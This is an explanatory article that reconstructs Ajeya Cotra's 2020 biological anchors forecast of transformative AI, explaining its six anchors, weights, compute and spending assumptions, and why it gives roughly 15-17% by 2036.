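# How likely transformative AI by 2036 was in the biological anchors forecasts of 2020 and 2022

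## How does the biological anchors model turn computation into a probability?

The biological anchors model is a method for forecasting when artificial intelligence will become powerful enough to transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set it out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra uses quantities from biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then estimates when somebody could afford it. This gives a probability for each year up to 2100. Cotra put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15% in 2020 and about 35% in an August 2022 update.

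Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted the report in September 2020. The announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that the conclusions did not reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The report consists of four long documents, along with a Python notebook and a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own assumptions. People used it even though it stayed a draft. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander calls it the landmark forecast of the early 2020s but no longer finds its central date in the 2050s plausible.

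Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that writers of the 1990s such as Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI once a computer with the processing power of the brain cost $1,000 or $10,000. Based on the falling price of computers, they put this somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks this leaves out most of the cost, because somebody also has to find the program that such a computer would run. Most of the model estimates the cost of that search.

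### Transformative AI and the year 2036

The term "transformative AI" (TAI) comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns only the AI's effects, so it leaves open whether the AI is conscious or can do everything a person can.

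Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, so TAI would cut the doubling time to about two and a half years. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* expresses the same threshold as growth in world output of 20–30% a year. For the calculation, Cotra imagines one trained system, a "transformative model", that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it across the economy.

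The year 2036 comes from the same 2016 post. Karnofsky put the probability of TAI within the next 20 years at 10% or more, and called this view moderately robust. Karnofsky was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would yield a probability of at least 1%. The evidence came mostly from many undocumented conversations, and Karnofsky did not expect it to convince many readers.

Cotra's report was in part a test of that claim. Cotra told Filan that the exact deadline was "a little arbitrary", but a good deal of money depended on the general answer. If the probability of TAI within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent, Open Philanthropy would put more into AI risk and could aim its grants at particular institutions and techniques. If there had been no plausible story for TAI in the next 30 years, slower work would have looked better, such as programmes for high-school students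 who might become researchers a generation later. The test was not fully independent, because it took place inside the organisation that had made the claim, and Dario Amodei was a technical adviser both to Karnofsky in 2016 and to Cotra.

### What the model compares

A modern AI system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running the network on many examples and adjusting the parameters to improve its performance. Forecasters measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft, had the largest training run of 2019 by this measure. It took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Because training runs vary so much in size, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

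One half of the model is a probability distribution over the 2020 training requirement, which is the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms and architectures of 2020. Cotra told Filan that the distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

The other half is a forecast of how that requirement falls and how much computation a developer can buy. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in machine learning, set out the inputs in a 2022 summary of the report:

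- Computation halves in price about every two and a half years, and levels off after a total gain of six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Cotra's starting point for 2025 is $1 billion.
- Better algorithms halve the training requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

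AlphaStar's cost implies about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020. By 2036 the price of compute would have halved a little more than six times, so a dollar would buy about 80 times as much. Spending would have grown from $1 billion to about $45 billion, enough to buy roughly 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Algorithmic progress would also have halved the compute requirement every two and a half years, reducing it by a factor of about 80 by 2036. By this rough calculation, a model that needed 3 × 10³¹ FLOP with the methods of 2020 would be just about affordable in 2036.

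Cotra told Filan that the estimate of algorithmic progress was probably the worst of the inputs outside the anchors, and that there was "basically nothing to go on" for where that progress would level off. For a date as early as 2036, the levelling-off points matter less than the rates, because none of the curves levels off until about 2060.

The forecast is based on computation partly because computation is much easier to count than ideas. Epoch AI also points out that many successful techniques in machine learning were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them at scale. Even so, the date when a training run becomes affordable is a stand-in for the date of TAI. TAI could come earlier if a collection of specialised systems transformed the economy before any single model could, or later if developers could afford the computation but lacked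 suitable data or training environments.

### The six anchors and their weights

If the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, the computation that went into making a human brain should help us estimate how much computation it would take to make a transformative model. Nobody knows which computation to count, so Cotra uses six hypotheses, called anchors.

- **Lifetime.** A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, gets through 10²⁴ FLOP on the way to adulthood. Cotra starts from that figure and moves the median up by about three orders of magnitude, since machines learn less efficiently than children.
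- **Short horizon neural network.** Developers train a network on the scale of the brain much as they train networks today, and each training example takes between a second and about 17 minutes of experience.
- **Medium horizon neural network.** The network is the same, but one example takes between 17 minutes and about 12 days.
- **Long horizon neural network.** Here one example takes between 12 days and 32 years.
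- **Genome.** The model costs as much to run as the neural networks above, but has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, some 750 million. One example takes a year or more.
- **Evolution.** Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans. Cotra multiplies 10²⁵ FLOP per second by 10¹⁶ seconds to get 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Each anchor gives a distribution, and Cotra gives each distribution a weight. The table lists them from the cheapest to the most expensive.

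| Anchor | Median 2020 training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon neural network | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon neural network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon neural network | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of them | above the evolution anchor | 10% |

These weights come from Part 3 of Cotra's report. Epoch AI's summary swaps two of them, giving 15% to the short horizon anchor and 20% to the long. The difference affects the probability of early dates, because the short horizon anchor requires far less computation.

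An anchor's weight is the probability that it describes the minimum computation needed to train a transformative model. Cotra thinks there is about an 80% chance that a training run on the scale of the long horizon anchor, or a smaller one, would produce such a model. The long horizon anchor's weight is only 15% because it covers just the cases where no smaller run would work. The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the computation needed to rerun evolution would be too little. In that case Cotra assumes no TAI this century, and calls the assumption somewhat conservative.

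The weights are judgements. Cotra told Filan that choosing them was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise" and that nearly all the criticism of the report had been about them.

### From a brain to a training bill

The lifetime and evolution anchors give a number of FLOP directly. For the other four Cotra needs a way to get from the size of a model to the cost of training it, and uses this formula:

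**Training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per horizon) × (number of horizons)**

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Computers can run at almost any speed, and measuring computation per subjective second removes the effect of that speed. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person uses a thousand times as many FLOP per clock second as it would at human reading speed, but the same number per subjective second.

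The estimate of FLOP per subjective second starts with the brain, which Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, put at around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. He reasoned that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP. Cotra raises this estimate by a couple of orders of magnitude because human designs tend to be that much worse than their natural counterparts, as cameras are worse than eyes. She then lowers it by about one order of magnitude because the model does not have to do everything a brain does. That leaves a median of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times the estimate for the brain. Cotra's distribution is wide partly because of serious objections to the brain estimate, chiefly that neurons may do much more computation than a count of synapses suggests.

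The middle term of the formula, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience, in subjective time, that a model needs before one training example shows whether it did better or worse. Cotra gave Filan several examples. When a language model predicts a word, the guess can be checked at once. A StarCraft program might play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. Someone working on a hard problem from a mathematics textbook could spend an hour before checking the answer. An animal lives for years, and the only result that counts for evolution is whether it reproduced.

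A long task can have a short effective horizon, because learning it does not always require long examples. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 lay summary of the model, Karnofsky gives the example of a system that has learned to write a good next sentence. It can write an essay one sentence at a time, without having trained on writing whole essays. If scientific research breaks into short steps in the same way, its effective horizon could be quite short, but otherwise each training example may take months or years.

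Cotra calls the horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty in the neural network anchors, and a calculation in the report shows why. Suppose some fraction of the training data goes to skills that play out over a second, the same fraction of what remains to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. In 2020, nobody had measurements that could show which fraction was closer to the truth.

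Cotra therefore divides the possible range into three equal parts, each three orders of magnitude wide, and these are the short, medium and long horizon anchors. (Part 3 gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours. This looks like a slip, since the stated width and the stated median of one year both require a million seconds, or about 12 days.)

The last term, the number of horizons, is the number of training examples. It grows with the number of parameters:

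**Number of horizons = K × P^α**

P is the parameter count, while K and α are constants that Cotra estimates from theory and from experiments on existing networks. The central value of α is 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many examples. It also needs more computation to process each example, so training it takes roughly 60 times as much computation in total. For a transformative neural network, Cotra puts the parameter count at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the upper estimate for the number of synapses in the brain.

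Cotra works through a smaller case, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. A person takes a few hours to learn a game, and Cotra sets the horizon at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. The model is between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 billion parameters. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, it needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples. Multiplying the three terms gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. If one-second examples had been enough to teach the same skill, training would have cost less than $100,000.

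### Adding up the anchors

Cotra adjusts the six distributions before combining them, because some of them, especially the lifetime anchor, give a real chance that a transformative model would already have been cheap to train. Cotra thinks some company would have trained one if that were true. The adjustment removes all probability below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the AlphaStar training run, and part of the probability between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The distributions keep their shape above 10²⁷ FLOP.

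The forecast is then a weighted sum:

**P(affordable by year y) = sum over anchors of [weight × P(requirement in year y ≤ affordable compute in year y)]**

The requirement in year y is the 2020 training requirement, reduced by algorithmic progress. It is a probability distribution, so there is some chance that it falls below any given level. Affordable compute is a single number for each year. Cotra handles uncertainty about prices and budgets by running separate conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast, rather than including it in the calculation.

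A made-up example with two anchors shows how the sum works. Anchor A has a weight of 40%, and its 2020 requirement is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP. Anchor B has a weight of 50%, and its requirement is spread in the same way from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP. The remaining 10% is for the possibility that neither anchor is right.

For example, if developers can afford 10²⁹ FLOP in a given year and better algorithms have cut requirements a hundredfold, Anchor A now runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP, and half of that range is affordable. Anchor B runs from 10³¹ to 10³⁷ FLOP, and none of it is affordable. Anchor A has a weight of 0.4 and Anchor B has a weight of 0.5, so the forecast is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0, or 20%.

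If 10³² FLOP is affordable in a later year and requirements have fallen a thousandfold, all of anchor A is affordable, and so is a third of anchor B, which now runs from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ FLOP. The forecast rises to 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × ⅓, or about 57%. If computation kept getting cheaper, the total would eventually level off at 90%, because the remaining 10% is assigned to neither anchor. Cotra's own model has the same 90% ceiling for this century.

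## How much probability did the 2020 draft put on transformative AI by 2036?

Cotra's 2020 model gives about a 17% chance that a developer could afford enough computing power to train a transformative model by 2036. She judged the chance that TAI would arrive by then to be slightly lower, at roughly 15%.

### The forecast year by year

Part 4 of Cotra's report charts the model's probability for each year. The table's figures for 2028 to 2036 come from online discussions in which readers transcribed the model's values. The later figures come from Epoch AI's summary and from Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with the predictions of a 2022 forecasting tournament.

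| Year | Chance that a transformative model is affordable | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5.2% | Reader's transcription |
| 2030 | 7.7% | Reader's transcription; Hadshar and Epoch AI both give about 8% |
| 2031 | 9.1% | Reader's transcription |
| 2032 | 10.6% | Reader's transcription |
| 2036 | 17.4% | Reader's transcription |
| 2050 | 46–47% | Hadshar (46%) and Epoch AI (47%) |
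| 2100 | 78% | Hadshar and Epoch AI |

The curve rises by a little over one percentage point a year in the late 2020s and by about 1.7 points a year between 2032 and 2036. It rises fastest after that, at about two points a year until 2050, and then flattens. The curve reaches nearly a third of its 2036 value by 2028, eight years after Cotra finished the report.

In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco give Cotra's best guess for the probability of transformative AI by 2036 as 18%, though the second digit means little. The median year is also imprecise. Epoch AI reads it as 2052, and a commenter who checked Cotra's spreadsheet found 2053. Cotra reports it as 2050, which Epoch AI explains is rounded to avoid suggesting too much precision.

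In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls the 2020 draft's bottom line as a roughly 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050. This was close to her all-things-considered views at the time, though they "bounced around quite a lot". Her personal forecast reached 10% in about 2032 and 60% in about 2064. The model closely matches her forecast in the early years, also reaching 10% at about the start of 2032.

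Cotra adds that other ways of thinking about timelines gave little reason to doubt these numbers. The other estimates Simon and Vasco collected for 2036 fall on both sides of 15%. They read a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues as giving 25%. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative Priors*, which forecasts from very general facts about how long research fields take to succeed, gives 8%. Both estimates are for machines being able to do nearly all human work, which is somewhat different from a tenfold speed-up in growth.

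### What a developer could afford in 2036

One can reconstruct the training run behind the 17% from Cotra's inputs for prices, spending and algorithms. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the role of hardware in AI forecasts, Cotra models each input as a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling. The reconstruction uses plain exponentials, so it is only approximate.

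Cotra estimated the price of computation from the cost of renting a V100, an Nvidia chip, at about $1 an hour. She assumed that a training run would get about a third of the chip's peak speed. The V100's peak is about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a dollar buys roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, close to the 10¹⁷ that the cost of AlphaStar implies. The price halves every two and a half years, so a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. By 2036, after another 4.4 halvings, it buys 21 times as much, or about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

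The halving time is a compromise between two trends. Prices fell more slowly than this in the decade before 2018, but the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes of hardware. Cotra also expected a one-off sixfold gain from designing chips specifically for deep learning.

*Transformative AI and Compute* lists the gains that Cotra thought possible over about 20 years. More efficient transistors would give a factor of three and specialised chips a factor of six. Slower turnover of chip designs would give three separate factors of two, because manufacturers could spread their research costs over more units, buyers could use each chip for longer, and the industry could gain from scale. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of 144, or one halving every 2.8 years.

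Cotra had little confidence in any of this. In passages Hadshar quotes, she calls the price forecasts the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts. She thought her forecasts were most solid up to about 2040, which includes 2036.

To reach a $1 billion training run in 2025, developers would have had to double their spending about every six months from 2020. Cotra thought this was consistent with the recent pace and with what companies such as Google could pay.

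For the years after 2025, Cotra worked backwards from an estimate for 2040. The largest technology companies had $50–100 billion or more in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion each. A company might borrow 10–50% of its market value for a project that could produce a transformative model, so it could raise hundreds of billions of dollars. The whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the computation for the final training run, because there would also be salaries, data and smaller experiments to fund. She concluded that a developer might spend $100 billion on the final run in 2040.

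To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, spending must double roughly every two years, or more exactly about every two and a quarter. With a two-year doubling time, the largest training run of 2036 costs about $45 billion and uses about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

**Algorithms.** Cotra's main evidence was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that classify images. By 2019, researchers could match the performance of a 2012 program with 44 times less computation, which means the computation needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra used slower rates, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor. Image classification is a narrow task with a clear benchmark, so researchers can work directly on improving their scores, which they can't do for a transformative model before one exists.

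At Cotra's rates of algorithmic progress, each FLOP would achieve 9 to 45 times as much in 2036 as in 2025. The 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP of 2036 would therefore be equivalent to roughly 3 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If Cotra had kept the 16-month halving time, the gain would have been about 300-fold and the total about 10³² FLOP.

The next table repeats the calculation for earlier years and sets the results beside the model's probabilities.

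| Year | Spending on the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable compute (FLOP) | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $2.8 billion | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ to 7 × 10²⁷ | 5.2% |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁸ | 7.7% |
| 2032 | $11 billion | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 1 × 10²⁹ to 4 × 10²⁹ | 10.6% |
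| 2036 | $45 billion | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ | 17.4% |

Between 2030 and 2036, training compute, measured by its equivalent in 2020 algorithms, grows by a bit more than two orders of magnitude, and the probability of transformative AI rises by nearly ten percentage points. Each extra order of magnitude in this part of the forecast therefore adds about four points, so a factor-of-two error in any one input changes the 2036 figure by little more than a point.

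### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

Hadshar's list of Cotra's inputs differs from the reconstruction in two places. Hadshar gives 2.5 years as the doubling time for spending, which Cotra confirmed when she reviewed the comparison. However, the passage Hadshar quotes from Cotra's report gives two years, as does Epoch AI. With the longer doubling time, the largest run of 2036 costs about $21 billion and affordable compute falls to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Hadshar also lists 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar for 2025, which is Cotra's revised estimate from 2022 and almost ten times the figure in the original forecast.

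The ceiling on spending makes little difference by 2036. Cotra set it at 1% of the largest country's GDP after looking at two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and the peak of the Apollo programme cost about 3.6%, spread over four. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020 and, at Cotra's growth rate of 3% a year, would be about $34 trillion in 2036. The ceiling would then be about $340 billion, more than seven times the $45 billion that the reconstruction requires. Spending that doubled every two years would reach the ceiling in the early 2040s. Logistic growth would slow before then, but a standard logistic curve with these numbers still gives about $40 billion for 2036.

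The limit on algorithmic progress is closer. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra allows between one and five orders of magnitude of improvement, depending on the anchor. She reasoned that if a transformative model already takes little compute to train, as the lifetime anchor implies, researchers have less room to reduce that compute. An anchor with a limit of one order of magnitude would be near that limit by 2036. The lower end of the range is probably the better guide for the anchors that require the least compute, which matter most for a date as early as 2036.

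The reconstruction counts algorithmic progress from 2025, as Cotra's spreadsheet does, and the spreadsheet has a separate entry for any earlier change. Counting from 2020 at the same rates would raise the range to between 9 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. Together, these variations make the equivalent compute for 2036 uncertain by more than an order of magnitude, which changes the probability by perhaps five or six percentage points.

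### The conservative and aggressive versions

The uncertainty over the model's other assumptions is much larger. Cotra published a conservative and an aggressive forecast alongside the best guess, and Simon and Vasco collected the results.

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |
| Probability of TAI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

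Cotra wrote that any probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 2% to about 45% "could potentially be defensible". In the aggressive forecast, transformative AI is about as likely by 2036 as it is by 2050 in the best guess. In the conservative forecast, it is less likely by 2036 than it is by 2028 in the best guess.

A smaller starting budget explains only a little of the drop from 17% to 2%. Hadshar reports that Cotra's conservative figure for the largest training run of 2025 was $300 million. Starting from $300 million instead of $1 billion would cut affordable compute in 2036 by about half an order of magnitude. At four percentage points per order of magnitude, the probability would fall from 17% to about 15%. The other 13 points must come from different assumptions, such as slower growth or a higher training requirement.

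The three versions also differ far more about 2036 than about 2100. The aggressive figure is more than 20 times the conservative one for 2036, but only one and a half times as large for 2100. By the end of the century, affordable compute has passed the requirements of most anchors even under conservative assumptions. In 2036 it has reached only the lowest requirements, so the probability depends on exactly how much compute is affordable by then.

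### Why affordable does not mean built

Even once the computation is affordable, a developer still has to train the model. In 2036, a developer could have the money and the chips but be only two years into the experiments that come before the final training run.

Cotra did allow for the cost of this work when she chose her spending path. A whole project costs two to ten times as much as its final run, so a $45 billion run in 2036 implies a project of $90 billion to $450 billion. But her training formula doesn't account for time. It counts operations, whether they take a month or a decade. Cotra notes in Part 3 of her report that under the long horizon anchor, training would take too long unless the network ran thousands of times a second, compared with at most about ten times a second at human speed.

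The spending path also assumes that companies would expect an enormous reward for training a transformative model. Cotra asked how much a company would pay once it had already spent $1 billion on a training run and could see that reward. If investors did not expect it, companies might not pay for a training run even if they could afford it.

Slow adoption does not delay TAI under Cotra's definition. In the wording that Simon and Vasco quote, TAI has to bring the faster growth only "if used everywhere it would be profitable to use", so a model that could do this would count even while businesses were still deciding whether to buy it. Dating TAI from the growth itself would put it some years later.

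According to Epoch AI, Cotra thinks the model overstates the chance of TAI in the near term and understates it in the long term. The near-term figure is too high because the model leaves out bottlenecks such as regulation. Governments might find computation fairly easy to restrict, since only a few very expensive factories make the most advanced chips. The long-term figure is too low because the model considers only one route to TAI, scaling up the methods of 2020, and researchers will probably find others over several decades.

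A delay lowers the probability for an early date by a much larger share than the probability for a late one. If developers always took two years to build a transformative model after they could first afford it, the probability for 2036 would be the model's probability for 2034, about 14%, which is a fifth lower than without the delay. An eight-year delay would lower the probability for 2036 to 5%, but it would lower the 78% for 2100 by a much smaller share, because the curve is nearly flat by then.

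Cotra's stated numbers differ from the model's in the directions we would expect from this reasoning. She gives 15% for 2036, compared with the model's 17%, and about 80% for 2100, compared with the model's 78%. These differences are small. A delay of about a year and a half would lower 17% to 15%, and so would a one-in-seven chance that, if a transformative model is affordable by 2036, nobody has built one by then.

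Either would be a modest allowance for everything that has to happen between having the money and having the model. A cheaper route to TAI before 2036 would offset part of the delay, which may justify a small correction. But 15% and 80% are also the kind of round numbers people choose to avoid claiming much precision, and rounding alone could explain both gaps.

Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for a modest purpose, which the title of his reply to sceptics describes: *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra considered 2% and 45% defensible bounds for the probability by 2036, a range so wide that the two-percentage-point difference between the model's figure and her own hardly matters.

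## Which anchors supply most of the probability by 2036?

More than half of the model's 17% for 2036 comes from the lifetime and short horizon neural network anchors, although their combined weight is only 25%. Most of the rest comes from the medium horizon anchor. Developers can reach at least part of the range of training compute that each of these three anchors requires by 2036, while the other anchors' requirements are mostly far too high.

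The table compares each anchor's median compute requirement, from Part 3 of Cotra's report, with the compute a developer could reach in 2036. That compute is the 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP a developer could afford for the largest training run, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms after 2025. The gain differs by anchor because the model assumes the requirement halves every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor, every three years for the short horizon and genome anchors, and every two years for the other three.

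| Anchor | Weight | Median 2020 training requirement (FLOP) | Reachable in 2036 (FLOP, with 2020 algorithms) | Median compared with reachable compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 2.5 orders of magnitude below |
| Short horizon neural network | 20% | 10³¹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.3 above |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 2.8 above |
| Medium horizon neural network | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³¹ | 3.2 above |
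| Long horizon neural network | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 × 10³¹ | 6.8 above |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10³¹ | 9.8 above |

By this estimate, developers reach the lifetime median in about 2029 and the short horizon median in about 2037. But each anchor's distribution covers many orders of magnitude, so it can add some probability long before anyone can afford its median.

### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs before adulthood. In 2020, that much computation would have cost around $10 million, only ten times as much as training AlphaStar.

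Cotra multiplies the figure by about a thousand. She chose the exact factor "somewhat arbitrarily", but she has several reasons for making it large.

- Existing models need far more experience than a person gets. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. OpenAI Five, which plays the computer game Dota 2, had 200 lifetimes of practice, and AlphaStar had 10,000. None of them was close to being transformative.
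- If a transformative model costs ten times as much to run as a brain, training it costs about a hundred times as much, because it also needs more examples.
- Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thinks training a model is more like making something than like running it.
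- Evolution may give babies a head start, such as some feel for faces, language and the way objects move. A machine might need extra computation to catch up.

Multiplying by a thousand gives a median of 10²⁷ FLOP, with a long tail of higher values. A later adjustment for compute that companies could already afford raises the median to 10²⁸. An earlier version of the model left out the factor of a thousand, which gave its combined distribution two peaks.

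Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 5% because she saw two main ways it could be right and thought both unlikely. First, a transformative model might be much smaller than a brain, at 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, and learn from examples lasting one to ten seconds. This would require human designs to be far more efficient than natural ones, which Christiano's comparison does not suggest. Second, researchers might discover within two to five years how to train a very large model on vastly less data than the trends imply, but Cotra knew of no plausible way to do that.

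Other forecasters have given the anchor more weight. Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, gives it 10%. He also expects a transformative model to need slightly less computation per second than a brain, while Cotra expects it to need ten times as much as a brain.

### The short horizon anchor

Cotra treats every order of magnitude in the short horizon range, from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, as equally likely, so the median example lasts about 32 subjective seconds. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, such an example takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP is therefore enough for about 3 × 10¹³ examples, or one for every ten parameters.

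The short horizon median could easily be too low. If K is 1,700, as in Cotra's video-game calculation, the training formula gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* puts the median at 10³², and lists slightly lower medians than Part 3 for the genome and long horizon anchors. Raising the short horizon median to 10³² would lower the forecast for 2036 by about two percentage points.

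Training on short examples can clearly produce useful models, but whether it could produce a transformative one is a harder question. In 2020 Cotra thought networks trained this way could probably automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of human work, measured by economic value. In one of her examples, customer service, a developer could train a model on internet text, train it further to predict what human representatives say on recorded calls, and then improve it using customers' ratings. The calls last only a few minutes, and the effective horizon would probably be even shorter, because much of the training would go into producing sensible English, where the model gets feedback on every word.

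Speeding up economic growth tenfold would take far more than automating 5% of work. Cotra thinks a single model would have to replace people across a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. It would keep running into problems that were not in its training data, so it would need to learn new skills about as quickly as a person. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's parameters, is much slower. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players reach their level in a few years.

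Cotra's answer is meta-learning, using gradient descent to find a model that has its own, better way of learning. Meta-learning can require long horizons, because a developer might have to let two models try for months to see which is better at learning a difficult skill. Evolution also selected animals for their ability to learn, and their generations typically lasted months or years. Cotra takes that range as her starting guess for the effective horizon length.

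She then describes several ways to shorten it:

- People can reward behaviour that pays off later. Small children don't know why they should brush their teeth, but their parents' approval teaches them to do it anyway.
- Long tasks may break into short steps, as an essay breaks into sentences.
- Short tasks may teach skills that also work on long ones. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic from small numbers could apply them to much larger ones.
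- The part of a skill that takes a long time to test may be simple. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre strategy.

Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training computation. If so, the short horizon anchor could well be right. But shortening training examples from months to seconds or minutes would be a reduction of five or six orders of magnitude. Cotra thought a reduction of two or three was more likely, which would leave examples lasting hours or days, so she gave the short horizon anchor 20% and the medium horizon anchor 30%.

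Cotra may have been too cautious about the short horizon anchor, at least for 2036. She expected short horizon methods to need years of engineering, so she found them more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely over time, but hers keeps the weights fixed. Karnofsky reports that some of the technical reviewers also found her treatment of horizons too conservative, and he agrees.

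Six years later, Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the evidence has ruled out an anchor based on seconds. He cites METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Existing systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, but they fall short of artificial general intelligence.

METR's results show that being able to do tasks lasting a few seconds is not enough for TAI. I don't think they settle the matter, because they don't show how long the training examples for a transformative model would have to be. A model might learn from short examples and still complete tasks that take hours, which would count in favour of short horizon training.

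### The medium horizon anchor

The medium horizon anchor has the largest weight of the six, but its median estimate of the training compute required is more than a thousand times what a developer could reach in 2036. Its training examples are at least 17 minutes long, with a median length of 8.8 hours.

Cotra considers this anchor the most likely. Training on longer examples should let models do more valuable work, and some jobs divide naturally into tasks of about this length. A venture capitalist, for instance, spends hours or days learning about a company before deciding whether to invest. A model could be extremely good at that part of the job even if it couldn't manage a professional relationship over many years.

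Only the versions of the anchor that need the least compute are within reach by 2036. One is a model that learns from 17-minute examples and takes no more compute to run than Cotra estimates the brain uses. The shorter examples cut the median requirement by a factor of about 30, and the smaller model cuts it by a factor of about 60. Together they reduce it by about 3.3 orders of magnitude, just enough to close the gap.

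Roughly a sixth of the medium horizon distribution is at or below this level. The distribution has a weight of 30%, so it adds about five percentage points, more than the lifetime anchor does.

### The adjustment for compute that companies could already afford

Before the adjustment, half of the lifetime distribution is below 10²⁷ FLOP. A training run of that size would have cost about $10 billion in 2020, and much of the distribution is at levels that would have cost far less. Cotra doubts that companies would have left such a cheap model untrained, so she removes all the probability below 10²³ FLOP and part of it between 10²³ and 10²⁷. The share she removes falls from three quarters at 10²⁴ FLOP to half at 10²⁵ and a quarter at 10²⁶. She then scales up the rest of each distribution so that it adds up to 100% again.

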